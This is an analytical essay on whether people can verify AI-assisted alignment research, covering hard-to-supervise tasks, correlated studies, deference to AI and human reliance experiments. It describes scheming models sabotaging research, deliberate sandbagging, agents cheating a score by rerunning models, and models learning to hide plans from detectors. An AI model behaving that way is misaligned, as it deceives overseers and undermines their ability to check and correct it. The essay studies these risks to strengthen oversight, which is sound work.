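The software engineer Osmani (2026) is more optimistic in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*. Osmani argues that people should use their judgment to decide what a product is for, how the system fits together and what counts as good enough. Osmani also recommends that automated checks run early and continuously, and that people review the code where those checks tend to be unreliable. The agent should supply evidence that its work is correct, and a person should remain responsible for what is released.

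Whoever frames the question has a large say in a design, so a researcher who stops writing code and spends the time deciding what her honesty test must measure could end up with more authority in practice than before. But she has to put what she knows into her instructions to the AI, which the engineers in Bappy and colleagues' study failed to do with security.

In Lijo's example, selective review works better when errors in some drafts are much more harmful than errors in others. Suppose the researcher has eight hours to review 113 drafts. If every error is equally harmful, she does better to spread her time evenly, because the first minutes on a draft are the most productive. She then misses about 4.8 wrong drafts each week, compared with 7.7 if she checks 40 drafts properly and ignores the rest. But if errors in 40 of the drafts are ten times as harmful as errors in the others, concentrating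 on those 40 cuts the expected harm almost in half.

To do that, she has to know which 40 they are. Some choices are obvious, such as the argument that the model is safe to release. She probably wouldn't choose the code that averages a lie detector's scores, although Cooney and colleagues found their mismatch there.

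## Why answers about alignment are hard to check, and when to trust them anyway

Some errors would get past even a reviewer with unlimited time. If the researcher asks her assistant why so few of her model's replies look like lies, she could spend a month on the answer and still not know whether it is right, and her colleagues might not know either. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, think alignment research contains many questions like this. They argue that a laboratory could therefore release a dangerous AI while sincerely believing it was safe, even if none of the AIs that helped with the research were scheming.

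Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan that uses each generation of AI to study the next. An AI and its human colleagues estimate how likely its successor is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the laboratory puts the successor to work, and it then helps assess the model after that. The plan could fail because an early model schemes and sabotages the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next model, though then people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and ask what happens if nobody sabotages the research, but it is wrong and looks right.

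### Tasks without an answer key

The alignment researcher Jan Leike places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether a result meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write down an exact rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, but people nearly always judge it correctly. A task is hard to supervise when it has no clear criteria and human judgment is also systematically flawed.

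Reviewers' errors are a serious problem only if they are systematic, because a laboratory can deal with random errors by adding reviewers. Suppose each of eleven reviewers has a 70% chance of judging an answer correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will be right about 92% of the time. If a popular misconception lowers each reviewer's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time, which is worse than asking one reviewer.

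The analysis code is the easiest to check of the four things the researcher asked her assistant for, because she can run it on replies she knows are lies. She can check the threshold only in part, since she can calculate how many honest replies it flags but has to judge how many missed lies are acceptable. The assistant's choice of honesty test and its interpretation of the results are both hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues also count choosing which lines of research deserve more work as hard to supervise.

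Scientists have often been wrong for decades at a time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They were able to correct the mistake because wrong ideas in physics eventually conflict with a measurement. Fields whose hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology, correct themselves less reliably.

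Researchers who try to make AI more capable find their mistakes quickly, because they can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. Alignment researchers have only proxies, such as lie-detector scores. If they trust these proxies too much, they may not see clear evidence of their error until a model causes harm.

Answers about alignment are easier to check for today's models than for the ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues. They acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions while reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. People can also still judge whether a technique worked on a model less capable than they are. Bowkis and colleagues fear that techniques that pass these tests will stop working on models more capable than people, and that nobody will be able to tell.

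### Why the AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

People also do badly on hard-to-supervise tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why handing these tasks to an AI would make matters worse: optimisation pressure, mistakes unlike those people make, arguments that people cannot follow, the volume of research, and errors shared across AI-made studies.

Optimisation pressure comes from how companies train their models. People rate a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the highly rated ones. This removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss.

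Suppose an assistant makes obvious errors in 10% of its answers and subtle errors in 2%. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, which is about 78% of all errors. Training on their ratings then cuts obvious errors to 1% of answers but leaves subtle errors at 2%. Only 3% of the assistant's answers are now wrong, down from 12%, but the reviewers now catch only 43% of its errors. They find 1.3 errors in every 100 answers, and if they still believe they catch 78%, they will estimate that about 0.4 remain, when the true number is 1.7.

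The training did some good, since the errors that get through fell from 2.6 to 1.7 per hundred. The harm is the reviewers' false confidence. If raters also reward answers for looking complete, training could increase the number of subtle errors too.

An alien mistake is one that a person would be unlikely to make, so reviewers don't look for it. For example, an AI agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model under test can read the name. Reviewers who have seen this mistake will look for it again, so experience may make alien mistakes less of a problem. But AI models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very faint clues, and they could recognise a test from clues that no human reviewer would think to check.

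People may be unable to follow safety arguments for future AI systems. A safety argument for an AI far more capable than people might depend on concepts that people lack, or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. Even careful reviewers then couldn't find a mistake in it.

Even if reviewers keep up with the volume of research, a safety assessment that cites thousands of studies could have many more hidden connections between them. AI agents may also start to design the measures of alignment that other agents optimise. A flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that used it.

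Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-made and human-made alignment research, so their five reasons remain an argument that a problem is likely. They suggest an experiment that could test part of that argument, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

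Errors shared across studies can ruin an overall safety assessment even when each study is correct within its limits. Suppose, for illustration, that the researcher starts with a 20% chance that a model is scheming. She runs ten studies. A safe model always passes, and a scheming model has a one-in-three chance of passing each study, so a pass is three times as likely if the model is safe. The model passes all ten.

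If the studies are independent, she can multiply their results. The odds that the model is scheming start at 1 to 4 and shrink by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. That leaves odds of about 1 to 236,000, a chance of 0.0004%.

Now suppose that all ten studies depend on one assumption, for instance that the lies a model learns in training look like the lies a prompt induces. Say there is a 10% chance that this is false, in which case a scheming model would pass every study as easily as a safe one. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten is then

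0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1,

which is just over 10%. The odds of scheming fall only from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 40, and the chance is 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times higher than she thought.

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

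After about five studies, running more of the same kind adds almost nothing. If she instead tested the assumption itself and reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.25%. Splitting the ten studies between two unrelated assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being false, would achieve nearly as much (0.27%). So how her studies differ matters a lot, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time will never consider it.

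Some shared assumptions are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are hidden. Copies of one AI model have the same training and may well make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten copies is much less reassuring than agreement among ten independent experts. Human reviewers also share biases. Studies can even be dependent as a group when every pair of them is independent.

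The connections can also change without warning. For example, a new model might learn to interfere with its own training. Every study that relied on this being impossible would then fail at the same time.

The researcher could ask an AI to select the few studies that matter most. These would be easier to combine, but she would then depend on the AI's selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI design a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. A separate AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. People could check a handful of studies properly, but this idea is also untested.

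### Work that an experiment can check

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful, because a lot of alignment research can be judged by its results. In some work, success means a number goes up. In ordinary science people have to interpret results, but experiments and mathematics limit how wrong they can be, and for how long. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating both kinds of work. The record is much weaker for conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, where people can only think about a claim and argue over it.

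Alignment research includes all of these. When researchers fine-tune a model on insecure code and find that it misbehaves in other ways, they are doing ordinary science. In some respects they are better placed than biologists, since they can look inside the thing they study and repeat experiments quickly. Describing the dangers of AIs that don't exist yet and putting together a safety argument are both conceptual work.

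Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first and using it to learn how to automate the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people notice them. Automation would make experimental work plentiful, so they could try many methods.

One objection is that an experiment can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. The honesty tests really measured accuracy, and scores on them rose. Carlsmith's definition partly answers this, because it counts research as conceptual only if evidence can't settle it, however much insight the research took. Einstein's theory required a large conceptual leap, but people could test its predictions, so it counts as ordinary science. By the same standard, mistaking accuracy for honesty was an ordinary scientific error,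 and Ren and colleagues exposed it with data.

But somebody had to suspect the mistake before anyone could test for it. If an assistant tells the researcher that her test leaves out a step, she can check whether it does, but if it tells her that nothing is missing, she has nothing specific to check. An AI trained to produce insights that people can verify might still leave out many others.

Carlsmith also accepts that an overall safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to fit different kinds of evidence together. The disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is therefore narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI that is safe to use and as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe requires a hard-to-supervise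 judgment at every generation, and the ten studies show that running many good experiments doesn't remove that need.

### Hiring an expert you can't judge

Wentworth (2023) argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that people who ask an AI to solve alignment will be in the same position as the client in a comedy sketch. The client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, and the client takes the explanation to mean that it can be done in principle.

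The client may misunderstand what the expert tells him. He may also hire the wrong expert, since it takes some expertise to tell real experts from confident frauds. Wentworth borrows an example from the programmer Paul Graham, who thought American car companies made ugly cars because their managers had no taste and so couldn't recognise a good designer. Worst of all, the client doesn't realise anything has gone wrong, so he can't fix the process in the usual way, by seeing where it fails.

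The danger therefore comes partly from the client's ignorance, which a more capable or more honest AI would not remove. Wentworth proposes that the client learn more about alignment. Even partial knowledge should help, because someone who has thought about several ways a model can go wrong is more likely to recognise one of them. Better software could prevent some misunderstandings, but its designers have to know which ones to prevent.

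One response is that the same argument would apply to patients, company directors and homeowners, who often get good work from people whose jobs they couldn't do themselves. A review published with the essay gives the general reason, that checking an idea is usually easier than inventing it. The reviewer adds that if this were mostly false, even someone who had solved alignment couldn't convince anybody. But the reviewer agrees with Wentworth about a reckless laboratory, which could ask its own AI about alignment and then follow the reckless plan it suggests.

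Carlsmith notes that anyone who thinks human researchers could solve alignment by themselves, given enough time, must think they could recognise a solution. It then seems odd to doubt that they could recognise the same solution when an AI proposes it. Carlsmith answers that researchers know more about their human colleagues than about an AI. They usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to get things right, and without that evidence they have to be able to find flaws in the work itself.

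Checking an answer is easiest, relative to inventing it, when trying the answer shows whether it works, as with a password. Later events test other answers, as rain tests a roof. Wentworth's argument is strongest where no such test will come in time, as with a claim that a model is safe to release. Learning more about alignment is good advice in any case, but a researcher who has her assistant do all the work will probably learn less, since programmers who worked that way in Shen and Tamkin's trial did.

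### Ten failures that people can measure

A 2026 paper gives some idea of how AI agents behave when they do research that people can grade. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. They chose ten alignment failures that public tests can already measure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

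For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model with it, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The score on each test was the share of the gap the method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero overall.

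On all ten failures, the agents' best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 researchers who had published on these subjects and had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

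The test favoured the agents, which tried about 150 methods and kept the best, while the people never saw how their ideas performed and so couldn't improve them. The agents also left much of the misbehaviour in place. On sycophancy, they closed 23% and 29% of the gap in two comparisons.

People kept the decisions that are hardest to supervise. For deception, they decided what would count as honesty and let the AI agents decide how to train for it. They chose the MASK benchmark as the test for the agents to work on and held back a different benchmark. Before accepting any test, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model replies. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no noticeable difference.

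Even here, a person who read only the headline could have misjudged the results. The agents had to preserve the model's general abilities, and a method failed if it clearly made the model worse on any of three tests. But these tests were so small that they could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, although each lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

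The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, and two-thirds of those were attempts to get a lucky score by rerunning the same model. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and they point out that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Carlsmith warns that a scheming AI might also deliberately withhold good research it is able to do. As an invented example, suppose a model completes 20% of a set of coding tasks when the instructions present them as safety research, but 30% of a matching set when the instructions present them as research into making AI more capable.

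Someone who saw only the 20% would probably conclude that the tasks were hard. To notice the shortfall, a laboratory would need the matching set and a way to grade both. A hard-to-supervise task has no score to compare, and the researcher would simply receive a weaker analysis than the model could have given her. The five reasons assume a model that does its best, so they don't cover this problem.

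### Trusting the AI instead of the answer

People can also judge an answer by its source. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook, which a physicist can judge by its arguments and other readers can judge by who wrote and reviewed it. Most judgments combine the two methods. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts the suspect could invent one that good. If the suspect were much cleverer than the detective, the same alibi would be very weak evidence.

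Some researchers therefore think that people should plan to defer to AI openly and put their effort into making sure the AI deserves it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, describes full deference, in which AIs do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with risks from other AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. The argument is that people will have little choice, because companies that check everything will fall behind companies that don't, and at some level of capability nobody will be able to restrain an AI that turns against them.

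The proposal requires people to have ruled out scheming by means other than behavioural tests, because a schemer could pass any such test. They should hand over to AIs that are about as capable as the best human experts, and no more capable than the job requires, since less capable AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. The AIs need not be perfect, because good enough ones will make their successors more trustworthy, and those will do the same in turn. Greenblatt calls this a "Basin of Good Deference" and is fairly confident that something like it exists, but doesn't know how hard it is to get into.

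People would keep the right to correct the AIs or shut them down, and would still make the long-run decisions that depend on human values. They would knowingly give up effective authority over the research, but at least they would not pretend to control it by approving designs that nobody understood. Redwood Research also allows for partial deference, in which people hand over some kinds of task and keep others.

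Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, explains how an AI might earn this trust. Graders would score it on how it reasons, for instance on whether it responds sensibly to new evidence and identifies the important uncertainties, so they wouldn't need to know the right answer. To avoid rewarding the AI for agreeing with them, they would ask about topics on which they have no strong views, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, rather than topics like gun control. Developers would then ask several AIs trained in slightly different ways to research and debate a question like whether to release a model. Clymer thinks developers should defer to the result if it is better than the conclusion people would otherwise reach.

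Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, challenged this approach in the discussion of Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). He imagined a foundation that expects human-level AI around 2050. It holds essay contests to find its mistakes, but its judges always pick essays that reassure them. Yudkowsky asked how the foundation could use those judges' verdicts to train an AI that would tell it its forecast is groundless.

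Clymer answered with a chain of small steps. Developers would train an AI that reliably imitates a top researcher doing three months of work. Copies of it would build and check an imitation that can do six months of work, which would build one that can do a year's, and so on. Nobody at the start could control the AIs at the end, but Clymer argues that people could still trust them, because each AI would have to judge only something slightly more capable than itself. It would mainly need to rule out that its successor is faking.

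The weak point is that errors can build up. Going from three months of work to 32 years takes seven doublings. If each doubling has a 95% chance of preserving whatever made the AI trustworthy, all seven succeed about 70% of the time, or 93% of the time if the chance is 99%. These probabilities are invented, and Clymer expects the AIs to look for such errors and repair them. But that requires an AI that is still sound enough to notice the error.

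Other commenters doubted that several copies working for three months could do what one researcher does in six. Clymer conceded that this version of the plan was probably far from the best and served mainly as an illustration.

If a detector catches an AI planning to deceive its developers, training the AI until the detector stops flagging it may only teach it to hide the plan. One suggestion was to discard the model and train a new one by a different method, using the detector only as a test. This seems clearly better, although a laboratory that repeats the process often enough will eventually find a model that passes the test by luck.

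### A track record on questions nobody can grade

Deferring to an adviser with a good track record makes sense if the record covers the kind of question at hand. An AI has no such record on hard-to-supervise tasks, because nobody can check its answers. A developer can count the AI's errors on questions with known answers and hope that it is equally reliable on the rest.

A longer record on gradable questions doesn't add support for the hope that an assistant's reliability carries over to questions nobody can grade. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of the gradable questions wrong. The researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that it does equally well on the ungradable ones, and a 10% chance that it gets 40% of those wrong, perhaps because it has learned to give graders what they like. Both possibilities predict the same results on gradable questions, so she couldn't learn which is true by grading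 a thousand more. However long the record, she should expect the assistant to be wrong on about 8.5% of the ungradable questions (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%). Her belief that reliability carries over limits her in the same way as the assumption behind the ten studies.

A model that is reliable on one task might not be reliable on another that looks similar. The hypothetical model that held back scores 30% on tasks presented as capabilities research, so people relying on that record would expect it to score 30% on the safety tasks, where it scores 20%.

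Developers therefore need evidence about whether an AI's reliability carries over from questions they can grade to questions they can't. One way to get it is to test the AI on questions that look ungradable but aren't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, where the non-experts represent future supervisors of AIs that know more than they do. They also suggest research problems whose solutions appeared after the AI's training data ends. Clymer would withhold all information from after 2020 and see whether the AI makes the discoveries that people later made. Redwood Research proposes testing AIs on conceptual research that some organisations have done but never published.

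Redwood Research also proposes weakening the graders on purpose. Developers could train one version of a model with hurried or less skilled graders and another with careful ones, then have the careful graders test both. If the first version does nearly as well, its behaviour probably doesn't depend much on how well people graded it, which is some reason to expect good behaviour on questions that even careful graders can't judge. If the first version does much worse, the model picks up its graders' mistakes.

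These are sensible experiments, but each requires extrapolating beyond its results. Evidence eventually settled the problems that researchers have already solved, and the worrying ones in alignment may be different in kind. The AI may also be able to tell a test from real research. A commenter on Clymer's essay argued that preventing this would mean withholding so much knowledge that the AI might be useless for many kinds of research. Greenblatt expects the tests to help improve a model but doubts that they can provide a high degree of assurance, and he thinks the work would go badly if a laboratory had only a few months for it.

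Clymer's standard is lower, since the AI only has to do better than the people it would replace. That is reasonable, because people are also bad at hard-to-supervise tasks. Redwood Research similarly argues that any of several well-known safety researchers would probably have good enough judgment, although they disagree with one another a great deal. But we can know that the AI does better only if someone can grade both the AI's work and the work of the people it would replace. Laboratories that rely on the same AI may also all make the same mistake, whereas human researchers tend to make different ones.

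So far, the evidence supports deferring to an AI on tasks like the one Chen and colleagues set, where people choose and inspect the tests and the AI searches for a training method. It doesn't yet support deferring to an AI on what results mean for a model's safety. The researcher may have to accept her assistant's interpretation anyway, because she has nothing better. If so, she should list it in her safety argument as an assumption with its own chance of being false, not as something she has checked.

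## Working habits that help people catch wrong answers

The researcher could catch many of her assistant's wrong answers with an ordinary check, such as running the analysis code on replies she knows to be lies. Good intentions alone won't make her do it, since professional pilots and specially trained physicians also followed bad advice. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested several habits that might help, mostly on short tasks with known answers, and the gains were usually modest.

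### Deciding before asking

People can counter confirmation bias by reaching their own answer before reading the AI's. Designers call a step that makes people think before they can accept advice a "cognitive forcing function". Medicine used such steps before AI assistants existed, for instance by requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to do one of three things: decide before seeing the suggestion, with the chance to revise afterward, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

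| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the advice was bad, but people without any AI still did much better, and almost half of the forced answers followed the AI's mistake. The results of the three steps did not differ measurably, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting half a minute. Overall scores were nearly equal, so forced participants seem to have done slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% against 72%, inferred from the averages).

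People who liked or trusted a version of the tool more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A laboratory that chooses an assistant by staff preference could therefore end up with the one that misleads them most.

Cognitive forcing has had less clear results with language models. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to imagine a key step changing, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but it reliably beat only the group that imagined changes, not the group that did neither. The assumptions group also gave the most accurate feedback by simple averages,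 but the least accurate in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks.

Interviews suggest why the prompt might still be useful. One participant skimmed a draft and did not know where to begin checking it. When asked to list its assumptions, they reread the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information nobody had supplied.

Committing to an answer first is not enough by itself. Recchia's participants also answered before they questioned the AI, and ended up with the right answer only about 38% of the time when the AI was wrong. A person whose first answer was a guess has little reason to defend it.

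The researcher will often have no answer of her own, but she can still write down what a good answer must do. For example, an honesty test must establish what the model believes. The software engineers in Bappy's study knew the security risks but left them out of their requests. A written list would at least have given them something to check the result against. Writing such lists for 40 questions, at five minutes each, would take the researcher more than three hours.

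Her notes would also let her measure how much she relies on the AI. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, point out that counting accepted answers mixes up people who deferred to the AI with people who already agreed with it. If she records her first answer, she can count how often she switched to the AI's.

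### Warnings about error

Warning people that an AI can be wrong takes almost no effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning works by asking people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples and was wrong about all ten samples of one type.

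In the first experiment, people who had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of those samples, compared with 29% of people who had read nothing about accuracy. People who had read that 80% were correct, which means the same thing, misjudged 20%, which did not differ reliably from either of the other results. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut the error rate from about 30% to 17%.

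The third experiment repeated the second and added a group without AI. This time the warning made no reliable difference, with error rates of 32% for people who saw it and 35% for people who didn't. The group without AI misjudged only 4% of the same samples, so the AI was making people fail at something they could do easily without it.

In the first experiment, people who got no warning estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, when the actual rate was about 17%. They knew roughly how often it was wrong but didn't use that knowledge when they met a wrong answer.

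Other trials, of the standing disclaimers that chatbots display, have had mixed results. The warnings failed in a randomised trial in medical education, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026). In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a permanent disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved people's reliance on a language model for law school admission questions, reducing both over-reliance and under-reliance. No measure worked when the same study asked for numerical estimates. A laboratory may as well display a warning, but it shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

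### Explanations and evidence

Asking an AI assistant for its reasons can make a wrong answer more convincing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Working with the AI improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

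According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), Vasconcelos and colleagues found in five studies with 731 people that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). A list of the 50 replies with the highest lie scores, which takes a few minutes to read, would therefore probably help the researcher more than a paragraph on why the training worked.

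Showing people raw evidence may help them catch wrong answers better than showing them the AI's reasoning. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ten versions of an AI assistant for people checking facts in AI-written sentences (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Versions that displayed the AI's verdict and confidence led people to rely on the AI too much. A version that showed only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

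As the fact-checkers gained practice, however, even the evidence-only version stopped helping, and the versions that gave verdicts made their performance worse. A laboratory that tests its assistant on new staff could therefore misjudge how it will affect them later.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, sources also increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. But the dermatologists in Chanda's study were easier to mislead when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer.

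### Asking for something that can fail

A researcher can make answers easier to check by asking for them in a form that a test could prove wrong. For analysis code, she can ask for a small example whose result she can work out by hand. For a mathematical claim, she can ask for a proof that a computer program can check. She then has to confirm that the theorem states what she needs.

When the assistant interprets a result, a researcher can ask it to write down what its interpretation predicts before anyone runs the next experiment, because it can explain almost any result afterwards. Suppose a lie detector flags very few of her model's replies. One interpretation is that the detector never worked on lies learned in training, in which case it should also miss lies from a copy of the model that she has deliberately trained to lie. Another is that the model has learned to evade this detector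 in particular, in which case a different detector might flag more of its replies.

This is ordinary scientific practice, and the experiments on reliance don't show how much it helps someone who works with an AI. It also takes time, since the researcher has to train the dishonest copy and run the extra test. Its main weakness is that an assistant with a mistaken idea of honesty will write tests that make the same mistake. The researcher should therefore choose at least some of the examples herself, and ask questions about the code, as the highest scorers among Shen and Tamkin's programmers did.

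### Asking a second AI to object

AI reviewers find many errors that people miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) inserted bugs into code and found that AI critics caught many more of them than human reviewers, who took a median of 50 minutes. The human reviewers were contractors who helped train ChatGPT, and McAleese and colleagues note that they did not represent the best that people can do.

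Different AI reviewers miss different errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is worrying for the honesty test, because a test that never establishes the model's beliefs also has an omission. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so we don't know how many complaints a person would have to read to find the 93 errors.

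A second AI may have been trained like the first and so make the same mistakes. It may also accept the first one's false claims. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. When a note wrongly claimed that a missing safety check was present, the models' detection rate for real flaws was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same code. Notes that wrongly claimed a check was missing did not cause this drop, because the models looked for the check and found it.

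Instructions to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Having the AI verify each note separately, then showing it which notes had failed, recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second was smaller and could have been due to chance. The researcher should therefore give a second AI the code and the data without the first AI's assurances. She should also write her own criticisms before reading the AI's. In a very small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI critique scored a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

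### Hearing both sides

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with advice from a single AI, which argued for the right answer only about half the time. Their 68 judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

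Judges who had been right kept their answer in only 49% of cases when the single adviser wrongly contradicted them. Judges who had been wrong changed their minds in 75% of cases when it correctly contradicted them. So they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but an adviser that misled them half the time cancelled out the benefit.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger gain on little-known scientific subjects. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a single adviser again made no reliable difference. But the judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time. Many began with a false belief about the subject, and debate mostly brought them from below chance to a little above it. When several judges' votes were weighted and combined, accuracy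 rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Replacing the human judge with an AI gave mixed results. In one setting, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues also report that in earlier experiments, debate worked best when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

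Rahman's sessions took about 11 minutes each, so debating all 40 of the researcher's questions would take more than seven hours. She would do better to save debate for a few important ones. She must also supply the candidate answers. In these experiments one of the two statements was always true, but in a laboratory both could be wrong.

### Planting errors in one's own work

None of this measures how many wrong answers the researcher herself catches. To find out, a colleague can put errors in some of the assistant's answers, either by editing them or by instructing the AI to make mistakes, and see which ones she rejects. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) calls this exercise a reliance drill.

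A planted error has to be realistic and to matter. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a way to check this for machine-learning experiments. Reviewers see the original design and the altered one side by side and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair and consequential.

Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors and the researcher catches 13. Her detection rate is 65%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 85%. She could be missing more than half of such errors or only about one in seven. If she caught 65 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 55% to 74%.

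The uncertainty in the detection rate matters for the whole design. If each of 40 answers has a 10% chance of being wrong and people catch 65% of the wrong ones, there is a 76% chance that at least one wrong answer gets in. That chance is 91% at the low end of the interval for the detection rate and 45% at the high end.

The colleague should also count the good answers she rejects. She should check whether her objections change anything too, because noticing an error protects a design only if someone acts on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings when the AI's rating was a planted error, hardly more than the 17% they revised when it was correct.

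A drill probably overstates everyday vigilance, because a reviewer who knows that someone has planted errors is more likely to find something and so has more reason to check. Mixing a few errors into normal work over several months would give a more accurate measure, provided that the colleague who plants them keeps a list and removes every one before anyone uses the design.

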